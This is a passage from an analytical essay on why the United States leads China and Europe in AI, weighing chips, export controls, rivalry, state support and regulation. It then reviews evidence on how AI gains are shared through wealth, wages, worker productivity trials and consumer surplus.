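IFP used this sixteenfold ratio to estimate how long the lead should be. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so the lead depends more on the number of doublings than on the number of chips. Sixteenfold is four doublings, which IFP estimates should give a lead of about 13 months, or 3.25 months per doubling. Chinese developers close about half of that gap, or 6.5 months, by training on the answers of American models. Having four times as many chips would shorten the lead by the same amount.

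This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the measured gap. The match is encouraging but not conclusive, because the relation between compute and capability comes from years in which research methods and staff also improved. Some of the effect IFP attributes to chips may be due to those improvements. The starting ratio is also uncertain. With the sevenfold advantage from Foreign Affairs, the same rule would give a lead of about nine months before any copying.

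Copying probably doesn't fully explain how close Chinese companies are. Chan told the committee that their published research contains real innovations, such as methods that activate only part of a model for each piece of text. Epoch AI describes other ways developers with little compute keep up, including gossip, staff who change jobs, and public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Open science and an active job market help American developers learn from each other, but also help their foreign rivals.

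The United States also has a large lead in AI spending. Stanford's index puts private American AI investment at $285.9 billion. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone. He also reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

### Export controls

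Chinese companies have less compute partly because American and Dutch rules keep them from buying it. The 80,000 Hours podcast reports that the two governments have blocked sales of the most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019, and that American rules have banned sales of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. Huawei is China's leading chip designer, but only about 16 percent of the AI chips it made in 2026 used Chinese memory. The podcast puts American output of AI computing power at about 50 times China's and attributes the gap largely to the controls.

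The gap in chip output is larger than the gap in chip use because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Enforcement seems to have some effect. When Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require permits for chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

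Chan considers the controls a partial success. They have made large-scale compute harder for Chinese developers to get, but they have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. If that industry catches up, the controls will have delayed China but helped create a stronger competitor.

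Money would limit Chinese companies even without export controls. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, and Microsoft spent about four and a half times that in 2025. If a dollar bought the same compute in both countries, IFP's rule would imply a lead of about seven months. This comparison covers only two companies, but it suggests that unrestricted chip sales would shrink the lead without ending it. Beijing has also restricted supply. When Washington approved sales of an advanced Nvidia chip in January 2026, the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying it to protect domestic chipmakers.

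Comparing the lead before and after the controls would better show what accounts for it, but the main controls on AI chips date from October 2022, and Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries begins in 2023. Anthropic credits both innovation and controls but does not estimate how much each contributed.

### Talent, electricity and data

People who expect China to catch up often point to its engineers, power stations and data. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk that none of these makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips.

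On talent, she cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Compute attracts researchers too, since a scientist with few chips can run few experiments. The American advantage in talent therefore comes partly from the lead in money and chips, and it also depends on immigration policy. It is not permanent, because more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them stay there to work.

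Electricity is the clearest Chinese advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and in 2025 it added more than 540 gigawatts of capacity. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. Qian replies that industry takes almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power is of little use without chips. But cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips. If chip production in China grows quickly, electricity could become the main limit for American companies before it does for Chinese ones.

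Qian finds the argument from data even weaker. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and the large Chinese platforms don't share their content, so developers in both countries train on much the same web data. Raw text also matters less than it used to. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that the first stage of training, which uses such text, will fall from 67 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while the later stages, which depend on specialised exercises and feedback, will rise from about 5 to 55 percent.

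### Telling rivalry apart from money and chips

A defender of competition could reply that American companies have so much compute because of rivalry. On this view, they buy chips because they fear one another, and investors fund the purchases because each hopes to own the winner. Furman thinks the companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect if they were trying to dominate the whole market, as Google did in search. The defender's argument is plausible, and it would make the lead in compute partly an effect of rivalry.

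But rivalry among model developers cannot explain the American lead on its own, because competition inside China is at least as fierce. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese developers, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes a price war in China that may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. Much of the American money comes from companies established in other markets, such as Google in search and Amazon in online shopping, whose profits may owe as much to market power as to competition. The chips also depend on ASML and TSMC, which have almost no rivals at the leading edge.

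The United States has competing AI companies, more money, more chips and export controls that protect its position, so researchers cannot tell from the size of its lead how much each contributes. To separate them, researchers would need cases in which one changes while the others stay roughly the same.

| Change | Expected result if compute drives the lead | Expected result if rivalry drives it |
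|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies lose access to rented chips abroad | The lead widens | The lead stays about the same |
| Two leading American developers merge and pool their chips | American progress holds steady or speeds up | American progress slows |
| A developer loses first place but its compute does not change | It improves at the same pace | It improves faster |
| A developer with no close rival gets much more compute | It pulls further ahead | It gains little |

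To use such cases, researchers would need to know how much compute each developer spent on each model, when training finished, and how many people worked on it. Companies keep most of this secret, and public release dates are a poor substitute for the dates when training finished.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder, which may test IFP's estimate of the value of copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. If IFP is right, the American lead should grow from about 6.5 months toward 13 as Chinese developers use up what they have already collected. If the lead stays the same while the safeguards hold, chips and copying explain less of the race than IFP's estimate implies.

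## China and Europe as comparison cases

China and Europe combine competition, money and chips differently from the United States. If competition between private companies is the West's distinctive advantage, China should have less of it, and so should Western countries that trail in AI.

### China's crowded field

In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) specialise in AI, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent build models alongside much larger businesses. Less expected entrants include the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. According to Gul, Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within 12 months handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter. Meituan released a model trained entirely on Chinese chips in June 2026, and by the end of that month it was among OpenRouter's top three.

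These companies are in a price war that grew out of a rush to copy ChatGPT. Chinese commentators call that rush the "hundred-model war," and Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes it in detail. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. The price that software developers pay to use a model fell by more than 90 percent. The field has since narrowed to a handful of leading start-ups, according to a cover story on Global Neighbours, so the number of models overstates the number of serious contenders.

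Most Chinese laboratories also publish their models' code and trained parameters, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress. *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a Chinese business commentary in Huxiu, attributes this to each company earning its money elsewhere. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away because companies that use them may rent its cloud computers. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek earns from trading shares. ByteDance earns from advertising and shopping, and little from AI directly. Its chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day.

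Developers cannot charge much for models that anyone can run. Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's fell from 25 to 18 percent. Under the inverted-U theory, followers should give up when rivalry is this fierce. Many have, but the leading ones have kept investing, partly because other businesses or investors pay for their research. Most Chinese developers also raised their prices in 2026, so the worst of the price war may be over.

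Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called the hundred-model war a significant waste of computing power, and many data centres have run at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Wang thinks Beijing tolerates the waste because low prices spread the technology and push companies to look for customers abroad. She compares AI with electric cars, where about 500 Chinese ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors' costs were so low that BYD outsold Tesla in battery-electric cars in 2025. AI exports may never be as profitable, though, because a rival can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, whereas car factories take years to copy.

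### What the Chinese state contributes

The state's main financial tool is the government guidance fund, which puts public money into companies in favoured industries. According to Wang, these funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments by the end of 2024, though governments had not paid in all of it. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies.

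Most of the Chinese state's support for AI goes to hardware. Since 2023, government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47 percent of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, mainly state-owned, have supplied another 14 percent, according to Huxiu's summary of research by Rhodium Group, an American research firm. Private investors supplied most of the money for models and applications. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, also found that chips get the heaviest support. The subsidies that could keep lagging companies competing have therefore gone much more to chipmakers than to the laboratories that build models.

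Economists disagree about how well the government funds choose companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) found that these funds backed companies with weaker track records than private funds did, but that the companies then grew faster. Private investors often followed the government's lead. The faster growth is partly to be expected because the companies started from a low base, so it does not prove that officials are good at picking companies. Wang's interviews with investors suggest that the funds choose less well. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want quick results, and more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target.

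The state also buys AI, and its contracts can give companies data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that sold software to the police. To separate the effect of data from that of money or reputation, they compared contracts with police departments that could collect a lot of surveillance video to contracts with departments that could collect little. Companies with the data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, that the purchases reduced later unrest, and that the suppliers then innovated more and became more likely to export.

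These studies are strong evidence that a state can speed up a technology without relying on rivalry alone, much as American military buyers did with early computer chips. But facial recognition is an unusually favourable case, because the police own exactly the data the software needs, while they have no comparable store of text for training language models.

China also regulates AI strictly, despite its price wars. Since 2023, companies have had to file generative AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. The models must "uphold core socialist values", which Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, interprets as a demand to follow the Communist Party's view of history and morality. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 filings and found that private companies dominated both building and deploying models. State-owned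 companies were secondary, with five models from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Registration typically took two to five months.

A delay of that length could use up much of a company's advantage over its rivals. However, the registry lists a family of models once and rarely records its updates, so the delay probably falls mostly on first releases. It also applies only to products for the public. For this reason, Recorded Future, an American security company, judged that the rules slow consumer products but are unlikely to impede advances at the frontier. The European Union's AI Act does not require such a filing and review before general-purpose models launch, yet Chinese developers are well ahead of European ones.

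### Whether Chinese companies can afford the race

Gul sees the number of Chinese developers as a strength, because if one or two fail, others can keep the country near the frontier, and a new contender can come from almost anywhere. The opposing view is that companies selling this cheaply cannot pay for the next generation of models. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

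In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright expected Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. Stan's *China’s AI financing gap* (2026) reports their finding that revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of that spending.

Model revenue covers only a small share of data-centre investment in both China and the United States, so the Chinese ratio is less damning than it sounds. Chinese models earn about $10.7 billion a year, or 7.7 percent of the $139 billion invested. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion, or about 13 percent of the roughly $800 billion that American data-centre investment will reach in 2026. Including Google's revenue would raise the American figure, but model revenue would still fall far short of construction spending. Data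 centres also last for years and serve other uses, such as advertising, so nobody should expect one year's model revenue to cover one year's construction.

The gap in total funding between China and the United States depends heavily on what analysts count. Lee, in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, counts private investment in AI companies, which puts China far behind. Researchers linked to the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, include spending on training and running models and find a much smaller gap (*China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, The Korea Times, 2026).

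| Measure | China | United States | American figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 23 |
| Annual model revenue, 2026 | $10.7 billion | $105 billion (two companies) | 10 |
| AI infrastructure, 2026 | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 6 |
| Total AI spending, 2026 | $220 billion | $840 billion | 4 |

Revenue is probably the most revealing of these measures, because it shows what customers will pay for, but the figures are uncertain. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) reports that Rhodium Group itself warns about annual figures for companies that grow this fast. Z.ai's revenue, for example, grew 20-fold between January and August. Part of the revenue gap is due to lower Chinese prices. A standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most Chinese models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's Claude.

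The large Chinese companies used to pay for AI out of their other profits, but this is getting harder. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in 2025, and were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. The surplus of the five largest American spenders also fell, from $191 billion to $14 billion over the same periods. They borrowed $163 billion in six months, mainly by selling long-term bonds. Chinese companies have hardly used the bond market and depend more on bank loans and selling shares.

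Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025, then 179 billion from private investors and the stock market in the first eight months of 2026. These sums are hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot afford to compete, but share prices can fall quickly. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43 percent between late July and late November. The state could provide funding, but its reported plan for a national network of data centres comes to only about $60 billion a year. The research firm Trivium China (2026) called the plan's headline figure "peanuts" compared with American spending.

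The shortage of money probably limits the size of Chinese models more than it threatens China's place in the race. China has enough AI companies that it could lose several and still have Alibaba and ByteDance. But it would lose the chance to train models as large as the American ones, which matters a great deal if compute explains most of the American lead.

### Whether regulation explains Europe's position

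Opponents of AI regulation often cite Europe as a warning, as Senator Cruz did in 2025. Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models is Mistral, a French company founded in 2023. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, while OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 60 times as much.

The best evidence on European rules concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use such data, and can face fines of up to 4 percent of their worldwide sales. Several studies found that it hurt smaller companies:

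- **Start-up funding.** Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that investment in European technology start-ups fell relative to American ones. An early version of the paper put the fall in the number of deals at about 18 percent. American venture funding was booming at the time, which may have exaggerated the difference.
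- **Phone apps.** In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third disappeared because of the law, and the number of new apps fell by half.
- **Use of data.** Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud provider. European companies cut the data they stored by 26 percent relative to similar American ones, as if data had become 20 percent more expensive.
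- **Market concentration.** Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect. They tended to keep the largest, including Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

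The last result should worry supporters of competition as much as opponents of regulation, because a law that restricts every company can still help the biggest. Together, the studies make it hard to argue that the GDPR did no economic harm. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because none of them covers companies that train large models, whose main cost is compute, and because the GDPR also binds American companies when they handle Europeans' data.

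The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, came too late to explain Europe's position in AI. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, such as documenting their models, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

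Expected rules can still discourage investors. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause of the Act. Mistral nevertheless signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that month, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leading American companies therefore work under the same European rules as Mistral when they sell in Europe.

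### Capital, fragmentation and competition in Europe

In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, gave the EU a report on its weaknesses, *The Future of European Competitiveness*. The report found that no EU company worth more than €100 billion had been started from scratch in the previous fifty years. Nearly 30 percent of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. EU venture funds raised 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent for funds in the United States and 40 percent for those in China.

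Draghi also blamed regulation, counting about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. But having so many regulators is a problem of fragmentation as much as of strictness. One European regulator could enforce equally demanding rules at a much lower cost to companies that sell in several countries.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, goes further in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), arguing that Europe lacks large technology companies mainly for reasons other than digital regulation. Start-ups face a market divided by language and national law, and European investors have less money for risky ventures. Harsh bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail, and the United States has been much better at attracting talented immigrants. The timing supports her argument, since Amazon and Google started in the 1990s, about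 two decades before the GDPR took effect.

One weakness in her case is that bankruptcy rules and national differences in law are also regulation. She is therefore arguing that most of the damage comes from rules other than the ones people complain about in the AI debate. An opponent of the AI Act could accept all of this and still say that another handicap would hurt Europe more because it already has so many.

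Europe also poses a problem for the claim that competition is what matters. In *The Great Reversal* (2019), the New York University economist Thomas Philippon argued that many European markets, such as mobile telephones and air travel, had become more competitive than American ones since about 2000. He credited independent EU regulators who enforced competition law more strictly. His evidence comes from ordinary consumer markets, and competition among airlines doesn't fund AI laboratories. Still, Europe's general commitment to competition has not been enough to give it a leading AI company.

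### Britain as a check

Britain has no statute on frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. Britain also has a single legal system for business, flexible labour rules and the largest venture capital market in Europe. If the EU's AI Act were the main obstacle, Britain should do clearly better than its neighbours.

In one sense, Europe does have one of the world's leading AI laboratories, since Google DeepMind began in London in 2010. But Google bought it in 2014, for a reported £400 million, before the GDPR or any AI law existed. DeepMind then needed its owner's money. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off a £1.1 billion debt. Few British investors could have covered such losses for years. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in Britain at $4.5 billion in 2024, against $109.1 billion in the United States.

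The sale fits Bradford's emphasis on capital and the view that frontier AI needs very large companies. It provides little evidence about the GDPR's effects, because Britain kept nearly the same law after leaving the EU. It also complicates the idea of national competitiveness, because British engineers and universities contribute to the American lead while a company in California receives the profits and makes the final decisions.

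### What four cases can settle

| | Rivalry among AI developers | Binding AI rules | Main state support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A few very rich companies | Few | Research money, chip subsidies, export controls | Leads |
| China | Many companies, fierce on price | Filing before public launch, content rules | Funds for chips, contracts, data | Close second |
| European Union | Few developers | AI Act, GDPR | Research grants, public supercomputers | Far behind |
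| Britain | One leading laboratory, American-owned | No frontier statute, but a version of the GDPR | Research grants, model testing | Strong research, little ownership |

A few cases are enough to refute sweeping claims about competition and regulation. China's AI developers compete with one another, yet China does not lead, so rivalry is neither distinctively Western nor a guarantee of the lead. China also has strong developers despite its strict AI rules. Britain has avoided an AI law, but that has not been enough to produce an independent frontier company.

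Four cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributes. Even if rivalry, regulation and state support were each simply high or low, there would be eight combinations, and four cases could cover at most half of them. The cases also differ in access to chips, private capital and the size of the home market, and the United States has the advantage in the first two.

The cases also affect one another. Chinese companies train partly on the output of American models, and the American lead depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and researchers in London. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the West can keep its edge only by pooling allied demand and production to match China's scale. On that view, the United States, Europe and Britain are more like one case than three, and cooperation between them may matter as much as rivalry between their companies.

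Changes within one place would make a better test, because much else stays the same. China is a candidate, since its government has swung between tightening control and promoting growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", when Beijing invested heavily and regulated very little. The crackdown on technology companies followed soon after. Comparing Britain with the EU offers another test. They have had nearly the same data-protection law since 2018, but only the EU has had binding duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. If the AI Act is a serious burden, investment in AI start-ups should now grow faster in Britain than in France and Germany. Researchers would have to compare growth before and after August 2025, since Britain was already ahead.

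## Who has gained: data on wealth, wages and consumer benefit

A country can lead the world in AI while most of its people gain little from it. There are now enough American data on the AI boom to test part of the critics' first premise, that unregulated rivalry concentrates wealth. The data show much more clearly who became richer than why.

### Wealth since 2019

The US Federal Reserve estimates every quarter how much wealth, meaning assets minus debts, each group of households holds. The Wall Street Journal analysed the figures to June 2026 in an article republished by Mint. The richest 0.1 percent, about 137,000 households, held about $28 trillion, or 15 percent of all household wealth. They had gained $14.5 trillion since the end of 2019, about $10 trillion of it from shares and mutual funds. The poorer half of households held about $4 trillion, or 2.3 percent.

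The wealth gap within the top 1 percent has also widened. Osmonbekov (2026) calculated in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the average household in the top 0.1 percent owns 7.7 times as much as one in the rest of the top 1 percent, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019. Shares and funds make up more than half of the assets of the top 0.1 percent, while the rest of the top 1 percent holds more of its wealth in property and pensions.

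In percentage terms, however, the poorer half's wealth has grown faster since 2019 than any other group's, so its share must be larger now than it was then. Reports that only the top 1 percent has raised its share since early 2025 cover a shorter period. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026), an essay arguing that inequality has become dangerous, uses the same Federal Reserve series. The top 1 percent's share of wealth rose from 30.9 percent at the end of 2024 to 32.5 percent in mid-2026, while the bottom half's fell from 2.4 to 2.3 percent.

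Both accounts are right because they start at different dates. Poorer households made most of their gains early, from pandemic relief and rising house prices. Share prices then rose much faster than house prices, and poorer households own few shares. In The Straits Times article *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, Moritz Kuhn, an economist at the University of Mannheim, described inequality as "a race between the housing market and the stock market". The bottom half has still become about 10 percent richer since 2024, before inflation, but the top 1 percent has become 22 percent richer.

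The Fed's Survey of Consumer Finances, conducted every three years, shows a similar pattern in its 2025 results. According to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*, the median family's wealth rose 37 percent between 2019 and 2022 but only 2 percent between 2022 and 2025. In the poorest quarter, median wealth fell from $3,800 to $1,700. But incomes rose broadly, which slightly reduced income inequality (Rugaber, 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*). That narrowing may not have lasted, since CBS News reported that in December 2025 wages were growing by 3 percent for high earners and 1.1 percent for low earners.

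The quarterly figures are partly projections. Federal Reserve staff fill in the quarters between surveys and forecast the ones after the latest survey, according to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The mid-2026 figures came out just before the 2025 survey did, so they probably relied on families' answers from 2022. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the method also assumes every group holds the same mix of shares. The figures therefore can't be used to tell whether the richest own more AI shares than other people. The households in the top 0.1 percent are also not always the same from one date to the next.

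### The Anthropic share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company had sold more than 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a share offering. They closed that day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households*, a Common Dreams article, reports a comparison published after the listing by Steven Rattner, an investment manager who advised President Obama on the car industry. By his calculation, about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, while the poorest 45 million US households, a third of the total, owned $432 billion. That averages about $82 million per person for the Anthropic group and $9,600 per household for the poorest third.

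The comparison held only while the share price stayed above about $97, and the price fell to about $89 the next day. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reported a close of $81.91 on November 24, which made the same stakes worth about $365 billion. The comparison also measures wealth after debts, so a newly qualified doctor with large student loans counts among the poorest Americans, and some households in the bottom third owe more than they own. These objections weaken Rattner's exact match, but a few thousand people would still hold wealth of the same order as that of the bottom third of the country's households.

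The gains are uneven inside the company too. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites two estimates. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 96 percent of the staff hold more than $1 million and about 600 people hold more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested shares. Both firms relied on models because the company did not disclose individual holdings, so outsiders don't know the exact distribution.

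Founders and employees own about a quarter of Anthropic, so most of the gain went to outside investors. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* lists the venture capital firms Lightspeed, Iconiq and Menlo, along with Amazon, Google and the sovereign wealth funds of Gulf states. Some of these invest on behalf of many people, including pensioners. Luck also affected who gained. The bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, sold its Anthropic stake for about $1.3 billion in 2024, and that stake would have been worth about $37 billion at the offer price.

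### Paper wealth and income

Wealth is what a household owns at a given moment, and income is what it receives over a period. The difference matters when wealth is held in shares. Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* put the seven founders' combined stake at $166 billion after the first day of trading. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, so together they turned about $2 billion, or 1.2 percent of the total, into cash. They must wait up to a year to sell more. All seven have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to charity, but the pledges are not legally binding.

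The United States taxes a gain on shares only when the owner sells them. An owner who never sells can borrow against the shares to fund spending, and the heirs can sell them without paying income tax on the gain made during the owner's lifetime. Large fortunes can therefore grow for decades without the gains appearing in income statistics, which helps explain how incomes became slightly more equal while wealth became less equal.

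Paper wealth can disappear before anyone spends it, as the week after the Anthropic offering showed, and its creation takes nothing directly from poorer households. But it can bring power immediately. Anthropic's founders have an economic stake of about 9 percent in the company, but a special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes. Rich owners can also fund political spending by selling shares or borrowing.

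### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most households live on wages, so AI's effect on work matters more to them than share prices. The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that pays millions of American workers. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

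The three economists compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same companies, so staff cuts made because borrowing had become expensive would affect the result only if they fell more heavily on exposed jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the task for them, and were much smaller where people use it as a helper. Wages hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people. In an August 2026 update, the economists put the gap at 19 percent but reported no widespread displacement across the economy.

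Critics object mainly to the timing. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and a tax change that year forced companies to deduct programmers' salaries more slowly. Software job postings were already falling before ChatGPT came out. The Stanford team replied that the pattern remained when they left out technology companies and computing jobs. Yale's Budget Lab studied the whole workforce and found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

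A Danish study found even smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than about 1 percent. Their result is compatible with the American one, because losses among beginners are easy to miss in an average over all ages. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (July 2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr similarly saw little evidence of job losses across the economy but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain jobs.

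### Trials of AI assistance

Experiments that give AI to randomly chosen workers avoid the timing problem. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent better. The people who had done worst without AI improved most, so the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

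Other studies of office work found similar results. When a software company gave 5,172 customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, the agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, according to Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. Beginners gained far more, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. In a randomized trial by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, AI raised the quality of work by 43 percent among below-average consultants and 17 percent among the rest. But on a problem the researchers chose because AI handled it badly, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer.

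Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave hundreds of small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who were struggling lost 8 to 10 percent. The results likely differ from those for consultants and support agents because those workers receive text that is nearly ready to use, while a shopkeeper receives advice and has to judge which parts suit the shop.

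Another paper, by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 2024 that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists in a large laboratory and barely helped the weakest. The university disowned the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

Beginners gain in the trials and lose in the payroll records, but both findings can be true. If AI lets one junior employee do the work of two, that employee becomes more productive, but the employer may never hire a second. The trials include only people who already have the task, so they don't measure this loss of hiring. Most trials also used models from 2022 to 2024, which helped with parts of a job, whereas newer systems can complete long tasks alone.

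Higher output does not necessarily raise pay either. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of the time Danish workers saved with AI turned into higher earnings. The rest went to employers, customers, or the workers themselves in the form of an easier workday.

### What users gain

Official statistics mostly miss what people gain from free or cheap services. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. To estimate it for generative AI, Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans to choose between keeping it for a month and giving it up for various sums of money. The average user wanted $98 to give it up. Across 82 million users and twelve months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, while AI companies earned about $7 billion from American users. Stanford's AI Index estimated the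 surplus at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

Users' gains are comparable in size to the owners' fortunes. At a 5 percent rate of return, a benefit of $97 billion a year for ever is worth about $1.9 trillion today, a little more than Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created, and that customers received most of the rest. Model prices are falling quickly, so AI's users may also receive most of the value it creates.

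A few people who depend on AI for their work may demand a lot of money to give it up, which can raise the average in these estimates. The figure does not subtract losses, such as the income lost by translators and illustrators whose customers now use AI. The gains are also uneven. Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less.

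### Separating the causes

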